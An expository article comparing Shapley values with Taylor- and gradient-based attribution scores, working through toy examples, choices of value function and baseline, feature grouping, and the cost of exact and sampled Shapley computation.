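# Shapley Values and Taylor-Based Relevance Scores: When Two Ways of Attributing a Prediction Agree

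## Two ways to split a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution splits one output of a machine-learning model into scores, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to that output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021), a review of explanation methods, gives an example in which a two-layer neural network predicts that a sample of concrete will have low compressive strength. The scores attribute the low prediction to low cement content and below-average age, partly offset by a high quantity of blast furnace slag. People use such scores to check whether a model relies on sensible features or on accidents of its training data.

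Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average the effects of switching features on and off in every combination. Taylor-based methods use derivatives, the rates at which the output changes as the features change. The two approaches give identical scores on some models but disagree badly on others, including a function as simple as the product of two numbers.

The model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ numbers and returns one. A classifier returns a score for every class, so $f$ is the score of one chosen class. The input to explain is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The baseline $b$ is a reference input, often all zeros, and the difference is $d = x - b$. An attribution is a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$. Most methods are designed to satisfy completeness, which means that the scores sum to $f(x) - f(b)$.

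Many different sets of scores satisfy completeness. For example, if $f = 3x_1 - x_2$, $x = (1,1)$ and the baseline is all zeros, the output is 2. The natural scores are 3 and −1, but 1.5 and 0.5 also sum to 2. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, present the rule behind the second pair as a warning. The rule divides the total in proportion to the absolute size of each term, so every feature's score has the same sign as the prediction, even though $x_2$ lowered the prediction.

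### Scores from derivatives

The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when one nudges feature $i$ and holds all the others still. The list of all $n$ partial derivatives is the gradient. A Taylor expansion uses derivatives at one point $a$ to reconstruct the function at another:

$$f(x) = f(a) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(a)\,(x_i - a_i) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}(a)\,(x_i - a_i)(x_j - a_j) + \dots$$

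The first sum approximates $f$ with a flat surface tangent to it at $a$. The second sum corrects for curvature, and its terms with $i \neq j$ account for how one feature changes the effect of another. For a linear function, all terms after the first sum are zero.

Each term of the first sum involves a single feature, so it is a natural choice for that feature's score. This first-order Taylor score is the derivative at the expansion point multiplied by the feature's change. As Samek and colleagues point out, a feature scores highly only if it differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it.

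The method does not fix the expansion point. One can take the gradient at the baseline, or take it at $x$ and multiply by $d$, which practitioners call gradient × input. Bach and colleagues prefer to expand at a root point $x_0$, where $f(x_0) = 0$, because the constant term then vanishes and only the scores are left to account for $f(x)$. In their setting, a positive output means that the class is present and a negative output means that it is absent, so a root is a point of maximal uncertainty. They want the root close to $x$ to keep the neglected higher-order terms small. They object to using the gradient at $x$ because it has no direct relationship to the value $f(x)$ and may point towards a nearby optimum of the function when the decision boundary lies in a different direction.

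### Scores from coalitions

The game-theoretic route needs no derivatives. Treat the features as players. A coalition $S$ is a set of features that keep their values from $x$ while the rest take their values from $b$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output on that mixed input, minus $f(b)$. So $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and for the set $N$ of all features $v(N) = f(x) - f(b)$. (Averaging the missing features over data is another common choice, and it can change the scores.) The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

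$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in the output when $i$ joins $S$. The weight comes from adding the features one at a time in a random order. The members of $S$ can be arranged before $i$ in $|S|!$ ways and the remaining $n-1-|S|$ features after it in $(n-1-|S|)!$ ways, out of $n!$ possible orders. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$, and the Shapley value is the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all orders.

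In the lecture notes *The Shapley Value*, Narahari (2012) works through a game with three players. Player 1 together with at least one of the others earns 300, and every other coalition earns nothing. Player 1 adds 300 in four of the six possible orders, all except the two where it comes first, so its Shapley value is 4/6 of 300, or 200. Player 2 adds 300 only in the order 1, 2, 3, and Player 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2, so each gets 50.

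Why this average and no other? The usual defence is axiomatic. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, list four conditions that only the Shapley value meets:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to $v(N)$. This is completeness under its game-theoretic name.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
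- Dummy: if adding $i$ never changes the value of any coalition, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- Linearity (they call it additivity): the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each.

### Why only one rule fits the axioms

The proof, which Narahari gives in full, starts with a simple kind of game called a unanimity game, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains every feature in some non-empty set $T$, and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ are dummies and get 0. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, since removing any one of them reduces the payoff to 0, so by symmetry they get equal scores. By efficiency those scores sum to 1. The axioms therefore require each member of $T$ to get exactly $1/|T|$, or $c/|T|$ if the payoff is $c$ instead of 1.

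The other half of the argument is that every value function is a sum of unanimity games, in exactly one way. There are $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets $T$, and just as many values $v(S)$ to match. One finds the payoffs by working up from the smallest sets:

$$I(S) = v(S) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subsetneq S} I(T).$$

The number $I(S)$ is the part of $v$ that appears only when all of $S$ are present together. It goes by the name of interaction dividend, or Harsanyi dividend. Linearity then lets one add up the shares:

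$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

Any rule that satisfies the axioms must give these scores. The formula with the factorials satisfies them, so it is the same rule. In Narahari's game, the dividends are 300 for players 1 and 2, 300 for players 1 and 3, and −300 for all three together. The last dividend is negative because only one 300 is available and the first two dividends count it twice. Player 1 gets 150 + 150 − 100 = 200, as before.

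Štrumbelj and Kononenko first defined a feature's score as an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, reasoning that an interaction would not exist if any of its members were missing. They then proved that this score is the Shapley value.

According to *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Shapley's original theorem concerned superadditive games, in which merging two separate coalitions never lowers their total value. Models often violate that condition, but the argument above does not use it.

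The equal split is also the natural assumption to question. It is hard to fault if $v$ is all we know about the model, but $v$ covers only the $2^n$ inputs where each feature takes its value from either $x$ or $b$. Derivatives depend on how $f$ behaves between those inputs, so a method that uses them may have reason to treat two members of a coalition differently.

### The product of two features

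Let $f = x_1 x_2$, with $x = (1,1)$ and $b = (0,0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when both features change, so this is a unanimity game on both features, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The gradient of $f$ is $(x_2, x_1)$. Since $d = (1,1)$, the Taylor scores equal the gradient, which is $(0,0)$ at the baseline and $(1,1)$ at $x$.

The second row of the table has the opposite pattern. When each input is 0 or 1, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ is the logical OR, so the output is 1 if at least one feature is 1.

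| Function | Shapley value | Gradient at $b$, times $d$ | Gradient at $x$, times $d$ | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

For the product, $f$ equals the second-order term of its expansion at the baseline, and the first-order score omits that term. When the derivatives are taken at $x$ instead, each feature's score is the amount by which $f$ would fall if that feature were set to zero. That amount is 1 for both features, so the scores sum to 2.

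The scores depend on which root point is used for the expansion. The baseline $(0,0)$ is a root of $x_1 x_2$, but expanding there gives both features a score of zero. The roots nearest to $(1,1)$ are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Expanding at the first gives scores of $(0,1)$, and expanding at the second gives $(1,0)$. Both sets of scores are complete, but each assigns the whole prediction to one feature. Bach and colleagues suggest averaging when several roots are equally near, and here the average is $(1/2, 1/2)$, the Shapley value. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from $b$ to $x$, also gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. So derivatives taken at the right points can reproduce the Shapley value for at least this function with an interaction.

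Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the expression (1 OR 1) to show a flaw in earlier explanation methods that masked one feature at a time. Masking either value alone leaves the answer at 1, so both values look irrelevant. Their method compares the prediction with the average over all four possible inputs, which is 3/4, and splits the difference of 1/4 equally, so each feature gets 1/8.

### How the two approaches met

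In a 1953 paper, Shapley proposed that one could put a number on the value of playing a game, as Roth recalls in *Introduction to the Shapley Value*. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions by treating the feature values of one instance as a coalition. An earlier version of their method retrained the classifier on every subset of features. The 2010 version keeps the classifier unchanged and limits computation by sampling the orders in which features join the coalition.

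Derivative-based methods developed separately. In 2015 Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that pass the output score backward through a network, layer by layer, while conserving its total. They presented it alongside their Taylor-type decomposition, but the two were less closely related than later usage suggests. They defined LRP by a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and they regarded a Taylor expansion of a single layer as an approximate way to meet them.

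Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then put both lines of work into one frame, building on *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). They observed that six methods all produce an explanation of the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The six include three versions of the Shapley value, LRP, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backward through a network. The sixth, LIME, fits a simple linear model around the prediction.

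Two methods can share this additive form and agree on nothing else, because any list of $n$ numbers, together with a constant, defines a $g$ of that form. In one of Lundberg and Lee's test cases, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earn as many dollars as the best score among them, which is 5. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. The gradient of the maximum at that point is $(1,0,0)$, so gradient × input gives 5, 0 and 0. Both lists fit the additive form and sum to 5, but the second man gets two dollars under the Shapley values and nothing under gradient × input.

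Lundberg and Lee add three properties to single out one list. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness requires absent features to score zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes in a way that raises or preserves all of that feature's marginal contributions. They state that only the Shapley value has all three properties, and conclude that every other method in the class violates local accuracy or consistency. They treat symmetry as redundant, which seems to be a mistake. A rule that always adds features in the same fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution has all three properties, but on $x_1x_2$ it gives the two symmetric features different scores, $(0,1)$. The conclusion holds if symmetry is also required, and it is then close to a theorem that Young proved in 1985.

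They also asked people to divide the credit in two toy problems, one of them the story of the three men, and people's answers agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is some evidence about what people consider a fair division, but weaker evidence about which scores best describe a neural network.

In practice, the choice often depends on how much computation each method needs. Computing exact Shapley values from the formula requires the model's output for $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features, which is about a million for 20 features. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many features there are, but it can't be assumed to approximate the Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six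 attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) makes the comparison more exact by writing both the Shapley value and integrated gradients as weighted sums of effects from a Taylor expansion. We can then ask which of those effects are present for a given model and baseline, and whether the two methods divide them among the inputs in the same way. If they do, integrated gradients may replace the Shapley value, which takes more compute.

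## Choosing the features, the baseline and the output to explain

Comparing a Shapley value with a gradient-based score makes sense only if both explain the same thing. The analyst has to decide what counts as one feature, what replaces a missing feature, which baseline to use, and which of the model's outputs to explain. The Shapley axioms don't settle these choices, because they assume a value function $v$ has already been chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that researchers have chosen many different value functions and got very different scores, so the uniqueness theorem can't justify any particular choice.

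### Three ways to leave a feature out

Most models cannot run with a number missing, so something has to take its place. Let $X$ be a random input from some background data, usually the training set, and let $\bar S$ be the features outside the coalition $S$. Three value functions are in common use:

$$v_b(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}) - f(b)$$

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

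$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The single-baseline version $v_b$ is the familiar one, with missing values from $b$. The interventional version $v_{\text{int}}$ takes them from a random background example and averages the outputs, paying no attention to whether the borrowed values fit the ones that stay. The conditional version $v_{\text{cond}}$ averages only over inputs that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$. If $S$ contains a person's height, the interventional version fills in the weight of anybody at all, and the conditional version fills in the weight of somebody equally tall. (Some authors write "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional.)

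The interventional version needs no new theory. It is the average of $v_b$ over background examples $b$, and the Shapley value is linear in $v$, so

$$\phi_i^{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[\phi_i^{b}\bigr].$$

With several baselines, one computes the Shapley values against each background example and averages the results. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) describes SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method and software, this way.

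Averaging the scores over the background inputs can give different results from averaging the inputs first and using the mean as the baseline. Suppose $f = x_1x_2$, $x = (1,1)$, and the background data is split equally between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The Shapley values are $(1/2, 1/2)$ with the first baseline and $(0,0)$ with the second, so the interventional scores, which are their average, are $(1/4, 1/4)$ and sum to $1/2$. With the mean input $(1/2, 1/2)$ as the baseline, the scores are $(3/8, 3/8)$ and sum to $3/4$.

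A gradient method therefore has to use the same background examples. Integrated gradients averaged over the two examples (expected gradients) also gives $(1/4, 1/4)$. Averaging gradient × input over them gives the same result as using their mean as the baseline, because the gradient at $x$ does not depend on the baseline. That result is the gradient multiplied by the difference between $x$ and the mean, here $(1/2, 1/2)$.

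### A linear model with correlated features

For a linear model $f = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, most of these distinctions disappear. If $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$, the interventional Shapley value and the Shapley value against the mean input are both $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Gradient × input gives the same value if the input is measured from the mean, since the gradient is $\beta$ everywhere.

The conditional Shapley value does not. Let $f = x_1$, let both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation 0.8, and let $x = (1,1)$. Then the expected value of $X_1$ given $X_2 = 1$ is 0.8.

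| Coalition | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0.8 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional value function, feature 1 adds 1 whenever it joins and feature 2 adds nothing, so the scores are $(1, 0)$, the same as the gradient. Under the conditional value function, feature 1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its score is 0.6. Feature 2 adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.4, even though the model never uses it.

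So the equivalence between Shapley values and gradients can fail even when $f$ is linear, with no curvature or interactions.

Functional ANOVA decomposition, an older tool from statistics named after the analysis of variance, explains where the discrepancy comes from. It writes a function as a constant plus one effect for each feature, one for each pair, and so on. The effect of a set $S$ is what remains after averaging out all other features and subtracting the effects of every smaller set inside $S$. The same recursion produced the interaction dividends $I(S)$, and *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) shows that the dividend of $S$ is the ANOVA effect of $S$ evaluated at $x$. Each of the three value functions gives its own decomposition.

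In the example, the interventional decomposition has one non-zero effect, $I(\{1\}) = 1$. The conditional decomposition has three: $I(\{1\}) = 1$, $I(\{2\}) = 0.8$ and $I(\{1,2\}) = -0.8$. The last is an interaction in the data, not in the function. It is negative because the two features carry overlapping information, which the single-feature effects count twice.

Fumagalli and colleagues also prove when the decompositions coincide:

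- If $f$ is linear, the interventional decomposition equals the single-baseline one with the mean as baseline.
- If the features are independent, the conditional decomposition equals the interventional one.
- If the features are independent and $f$ is also multilinear, meaning linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, all three coincide, again with the mean as the single baseline.

They also show that the single-baseline effects are the groups of terms in an infinite Taylor expansion around $b$, provided that the expansion represents $f$. The single-baseline value function is therefore the natural one to compare with a Taylor-based method.

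### The dispute over correlated features

Researchers have disagreed since about 2019 over which value function is right. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue for conditional values. They hold that $v(S)$ should be the best guess at the prediction given only the features in $S$, which under squared error is the conditional expectation. Real features are rarely independent, and they argue that an explanation that assumes independence can be badly wrong even for a linear model.

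Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, draw the opposite conclusion. Their example, much like the one above, has two binary features that are always equal and a model that returns the first. The conditional Shapley value of the unused feature is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is never zero. This is consistent with the dummy axiom because the axiom is about $v$. Learning $x_2$ changes the conditional expectation, so feature 2 is not a dummy in $v$, although it is one in $f$.

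Janzing and colleagues argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations among the real-world quantities those inputs record. To find the effect of some inputs, they would set those inputs to chosen values and leave the distribution of the rest unchanged, which gives $v_{\text{int}}$. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation was the correct quantity, and that trying to improve on it is a mistake. Because of this history, the value function defined in a paper that uses SHAP may differ from the one its software computed.

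Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection. Suppose each value in $x$ occurs only once in the data, as is likely with continuous features. Conditioning on any single feature then leaves $x$ itself as the only match. The first feature to join therefore gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and all features end up with equal scores whatever the model is. Smoothing, which treats nearby values as matches, helps, but the scores then depend on the amount of smoothing. They also trained a linear model on a diabetes data set with 10 features. The model used only three of them, but the conditional method still gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

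The case against interventional values is that they require the model's output on inputs that could never occur. Consider $f = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$, with data in which both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 otherwise. The output equals $x_1$ on every real input. At $x = (1,1)$ the interventional scores are $(5.5, -5)$ and the conditional scores are $(0.25, 0.25)$. The large interventional scores come entirely from mixed inputs such as $(1,0)$. An engineer who worries that two sensors may one day disagree would want to see these scores, but they would probably baffle someone who wants to know why this prediction was above average.

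In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the answer depends on the application. In one of two experiments, they trained a logistic regression on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their means one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. I would expect this from the algebra alone, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its mean.

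In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, a kind of linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional ranking, because it credited correlated genes that the model had dropped. When they instead fitted an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, interventional values did better than they had with the Lasso. Changing the model can therefore provide part of the benefit of conditional values without changing the attribution method.

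Sundararajan and Najmi worry that in a fairness audit, the conditional approach could give a large score to a protected feature that plays no role in the model, leading the auditor to think that it does. Chen and colleagues see the same property as a way to detect models that use a protected feature indirectly, through features correlated with it, though they concede that a plain correlation analysis can do this too. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values (2023)* describes the debate as ongoing and counts the difficulty of estimating the conditional expectations as a disadvantage of the conditional approach.

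The choice of value function is much narrower for a comparison with gradients. A partial derivative changes one feature and holds the others fixed, as do the single-baseline and interventional value functions. If two hospitals ran the same model on populations with different feature correlations, the gradients at a given input would be identical but the conditional Shapley values would differ. No score computed from the derivatives of $f$ and a baseline can reflect that difference, so gradient methods can replace conditional values only in special cases, such as when the features are independent.

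### Causal Shapley values

Another option uses knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) define $v(S)$ as the expected output after an intervention that sets the real-world features in $S$ to their values and so affects other features. Causal Shapley values are easily confused with interventional values, which involve interventions on the model's inputs only.

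For $f = x_1$ with correlation 0.8, the causal scores depend on what causes the correlation. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 to 1 raises the expected value of feature 1 to 0.8, and the scores are $(0.6, 0.4)$. If feature 1 causes feature 2, or a hidden third factor causes both, setting feature 2 does not change feature 1, and the scores are $(1, 0)$. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. Interventional values give the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn and in winter, although 13 degrees is warm for winter. Causal values can attribute part of the prediction to the season.

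Do-Shapley values require a causal graph, which has to be obtained separately. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by grouping coalitions that must have the same value given the graph. They also prove that one only needs to check whether the data determine the effect of each single feature, rather than of every coalition.

### Picking a baseline

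With a single baseline, the Shapley value and any method that multiplies a gradient by $d$ always give zero to a feature that equals its baseline value. If the baseline is an all-black image, black pixels get no credit, even where a black shape decides the classification. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the Shapley values are $(1/2, 1/2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with baseline $(1,0)$.

Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines: all zeros, the population mean, random training examples, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. Zeros are convenient, but zero may be an extreme or impossible value. The mean is central, but the mean of many photographs does not look like a real photograph. Random examples avoid relying on a single reference, but each one produces a separate explanation.

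Sundararajan and Najmi use the baseline to specify the purpose of an explanation. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so the baseline can have the same age as the applicant. Age then scores zero, and all of the credit goes to things the applicant might change. This is a good use of a single baseline. It also means two correct attributions of the same decision can be quite different because they use different baselines.

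### Logit or probability

A classifier usually computes an unbounded score and then converts it to a probability. In a logistic model, the score is the logit $z$, or log odds, and the probability is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Either can serve as $f$, the output to explain.

Let the logit be $z = x_1 + x_2$, the input $x = (3,1)$ and the baseline $b = (0,0)$. The logit is linear, so both methods agree on it. The probability is 0.5 at the baseline, 0.953 with feature 1 alone, 0.731 with feature 2 alone and 0.982 with both. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.453 if it is added first and 0.251 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.352.

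| Output explained | Shapley value | Gradient × input | Total to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Probability | (0.352, 0.130) | (0.053, 0.018) | 0.482 |

On the probability scale, gradient × input accounts for only 0.071 of the 0.482. The chain rule multiplies every score by the slope of $\sigma$, which is only about 0.018 at $z = 4$, and the scores shrink further as the probability gets closer to 1. The ratio between the two gradient × input scores stays at 3 to 1, but the ratio between the Shapley values changes to about 2.7 to 1, because each feature adds less once the other has brought the probability close to 1.

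The logit is the better choice for comparing methods because it removes curvature unrelated to how the model combines its features. Sarpong and Commey define $f$ as the logit for classifiers, and Chen and colleagues measured their loan experiment in log odds. The argument for probabilities is that most people can understand and act on them more easily than log odds. Aas and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with the probability that a driver will crash, where the scores sum to the difference between the driver's risk and the average risk.

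With more than two classes, explaining the logit of one class can give a nonzero score to a feature that has no influence on the classification. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a feature that raises every logit by 2 gets a score of 2 for each class. Explaining the difference between two classes' logits avoids this.

### Merging features into groups

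Let $f = x_1x_2x_3$, with $x = (1,1,1)$ and an all-zero baseline. The output is 0 unless all three features are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and features 1 and 2 together have 2/3. If we merge features 1 and 2 into a single player, the game has two players and the output is 0 unless both are present, so each player gets 1/2. The joint share of features 1 and 2 falls from 2/3 to 1/2, even though the model, the input and the baseline are unchanged.

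The two calculations can differ because the players in $T$ share the dividend $I(T)$ equally, and merging features changes the number of players. If one adds up individual scores, a group's share is proportional to its number of members in $T$, whereas if one merges first, every group with members in $T$ gets an equal share. The two calculations agree when each interaction either stays inside one group or involves equally many features from each group it touches. Interactions between pairs of features always meet this condition, so both calculations give the same group scores for a model with no higher-order interactions.

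Integrated gradients gives a group of features the sum of their individual scores. Let $z_A$ move features 1 and 2 together from baseline to input as it goes from 0 to 1, and let $z_B$ do the same for feature 3. The function becomes $z_A^2 z_B$. Along the straight line, both variables equal $t$, so the derivative with respect to $z_A$ is $2t^2$. Its average from 0 to 1 is 2/3, which is the sum of the scores for features 1 and 2. In this example, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on single features, at 1/3 each, but after merging, integrated gradients gives the pair 2/3 and Shapley values give it 1/2.

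Computing Shapley values for every pixel in an image is infeasible, so people usually merge pixels into patches. For example, squares of 16 × 16 pixels divide a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches. Gradient methods produce a score for each pixel, and these scores can be added up within each patch. If the totals differ from the patch Shapley values, the grouping alone may be the cause.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) study the merged version for tabular data in *groupShapley*. Going from 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. They prove that merging the features in each group gives the same result as adding up their Shapley values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because they use conditional values; with a single baseline, the separate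 functions are enough. They see no reason to prefer the sums, which are not Shapley values of the grouped game. However, the sums are the like-for-like comparison for somebody checking a gradient method, though they often take too much computation.

They suggest grouping features either by meaning, such as all those describing a house's location, or by statistical dependence. Grouping by dependence makes the choice of value function matter less. In the example $f = x_1$ with correlation 0.8, merging the two features gives the pair a score of 1 under both the interventional and the conditional value functions.

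### Categories and tokens

A derivative requires a feature that can change by a small amount, which rules out features such as words or a loan's stated purpose. The Shapley value can still be computed for these features, because the calculation only requires replacing one value with another.

Neural networks represent each possible value of such features by an embedding, a list of numbers that the network looks up. A language model does this for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to each entry of the embedding, multiply the derivative by that entry's difference from the matching entry of a baseline embedding, and add up the products to get one score per token.

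So a token is a group of features, which raises the same problem as the previous example. Suppose one token has the embedding entries $x_1$ and $x_2$, another has the single entry $x_3$, and the model again computes $x_1x_2x_3$. With the tokens as players, the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, and gradient × input gives 2 and 1. In a real model, all tokens have embeddings of the same length, but the number of entries that take part in a given interaction can still differ between tokens.

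The baseline for a token can be a special mask or padding token, or an embedding of zero. One can also delete the token, which shifts the position of everything after it. Deletion has no counterpart in a gradient method, so a fair comparison has to use the same baseline embedding for the Shapley value and the gradient method. Integrated gradients then evaluates the network at points between the token's embedding and the baseline embedding, and these points generally don't correspond to any token. The Shapley value with a mask token uses only sequences that the network could in principle receive.

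Categories stored as several columns of zeros and ones, with a single 1 marking the category, raise a similar issue. If each column is a separate player, some coalitions describe a loan with two purposes or none. Treating the columns as one player removes these impossible inputs from the Shapley calculation, but one must then add up the columns' gradient scores before comparing the total with that player's Shapley value.

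## Computing Shapley values exactly and by sampling

Once the analyst has chosen the features, the baseline and the output, the Shapley values are fixed numbers, and the remaining problem is to compute them. With three features one can do this by hand. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* uses a toy model that scores how much a scene looks like a study:

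$$f = 3\cdot\text{book} + 2\cdot\text{desk}\cdot\text{lamp}\cdot\text{book}$$

Each variable is 1 if the object is in the scene and 0 if it isn't. Suppose all three objects are present and the baseline is all zeros. The table lists the eight coalitions and what the book or the desk would add by joining each one.

| Coalition | Value | Book adds | Desk adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | 0 |
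| book | 3 | – | 0 |
| desk | 0 | 3 | – |
| lamp | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| book, desk | 3 | – | – |
| book, lamp | 3 | – | 2 |
| desk, lamp | 0 | 5 | – |
| book, desk, lamp | 5 | – | – |

The Shapley weight is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each coalition of one, and 1/3 for joining the coalition of two. The book's score is 3/3 + 3/6 + 3/6 + 5/3 ≈ 3.67. The desk adds 2 when the book and lamp are both present and 0 otherwise, so its score is 2/3, or about 0.67. The lamp has the same score by symmetry, and the three scores sum to 5.

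Every coalition's value enters the Shapley formula with a non-zero weight. If we skip one coalition, we can't determine the scores, because its value could be anything. For a model that we can only query, exact computation therefore requires evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions. At a millisecond each, that takes 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. Averaging over 100 background examples multiplies these times by 100.

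### How hard the exact problem is

Access to the model's internals can sometimes make the enumeration unnecessary. For independent features, *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. Subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the prediction gives the average output. To compute the Shapley values from average outputs, the paper evaluates the average under $n+1$ altered sets of feature probabilities. This gives enough linear equations to find the total value of all coalitions of each size, which is sufficient because the Shapley weights depend only on size.

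The average output of a linear model or a decision tree is easy to compute. Computing the average probability from a logistic regression is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Every known method for such counting takes exponential time in the worst case. When the coefficients are very large, the probability is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every input, so computing its average amounts to counting the combinations of feature values that push a weighted sum above a threshold. The same model is linear on the logit scale, where each Shapley value takes one subtraction and one multiplication.

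*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard Shapley values are to compute under different value functions. Single-baseline and interventional values take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that sum their trees' outputs. Conditional values are NP-hard for the same models when the distribution is given by a real data set. For ensembles that classify by majority vote, and for several kinds of neural network, even single-baseline values are hard to compute.

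These are worst-case results about how running time grows with $n$, and enumerating the coalitions of a network with 15 inputs is still feasible. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) adds non-approximability results, which concern error relative to the size of the score. Sampling controls absolute error instead. It can place a score within 0.01 of its true value, but it may not distinguish a score of 0.0001 from one of 0.0002. For neural networks, work on *Verified SHAP* (2026) seeks provable bounds on the exact values.

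### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over orders, so we can estimate it from a random sample of orders:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their values in $x$ one at a time, running the model after each switch.
3. Credit each feature with the change in output at its switch.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average each feature's credits.

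For interventional values, one draws a new background example as the starting point of each pass. A pass takes $n+1$ evaluations and yields one marginal contribution for every feature. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, and after $m$ passes the standard error of a score is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of that feature's marginal contributions. If $s = 0.2$, a standard error of 0.01 takes 400 permutations, and a 95% interval is then about ±0.02. With 50 features this costs roughly 20,000 evaluations instead of $10^{15}$. Halving the error takes four times as many.

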